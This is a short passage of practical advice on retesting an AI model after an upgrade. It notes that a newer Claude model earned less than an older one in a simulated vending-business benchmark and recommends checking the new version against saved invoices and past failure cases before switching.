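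A change to the model, its instructions or its tools can make earlier test results unreliable, even when the change is an upgrade. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the ranking on company handbooks but earned 17% less than the older Opus 5 in the simulated vending business. The gap could be chance, since the published margin of error for Opus 5 is about $2,100 either way, but an office can't assume that the newer model is better at the office's work. It should test the new version on the saved invoices and on any cases that have gone wrong since the last test, and keep using the old version until the new one passes.
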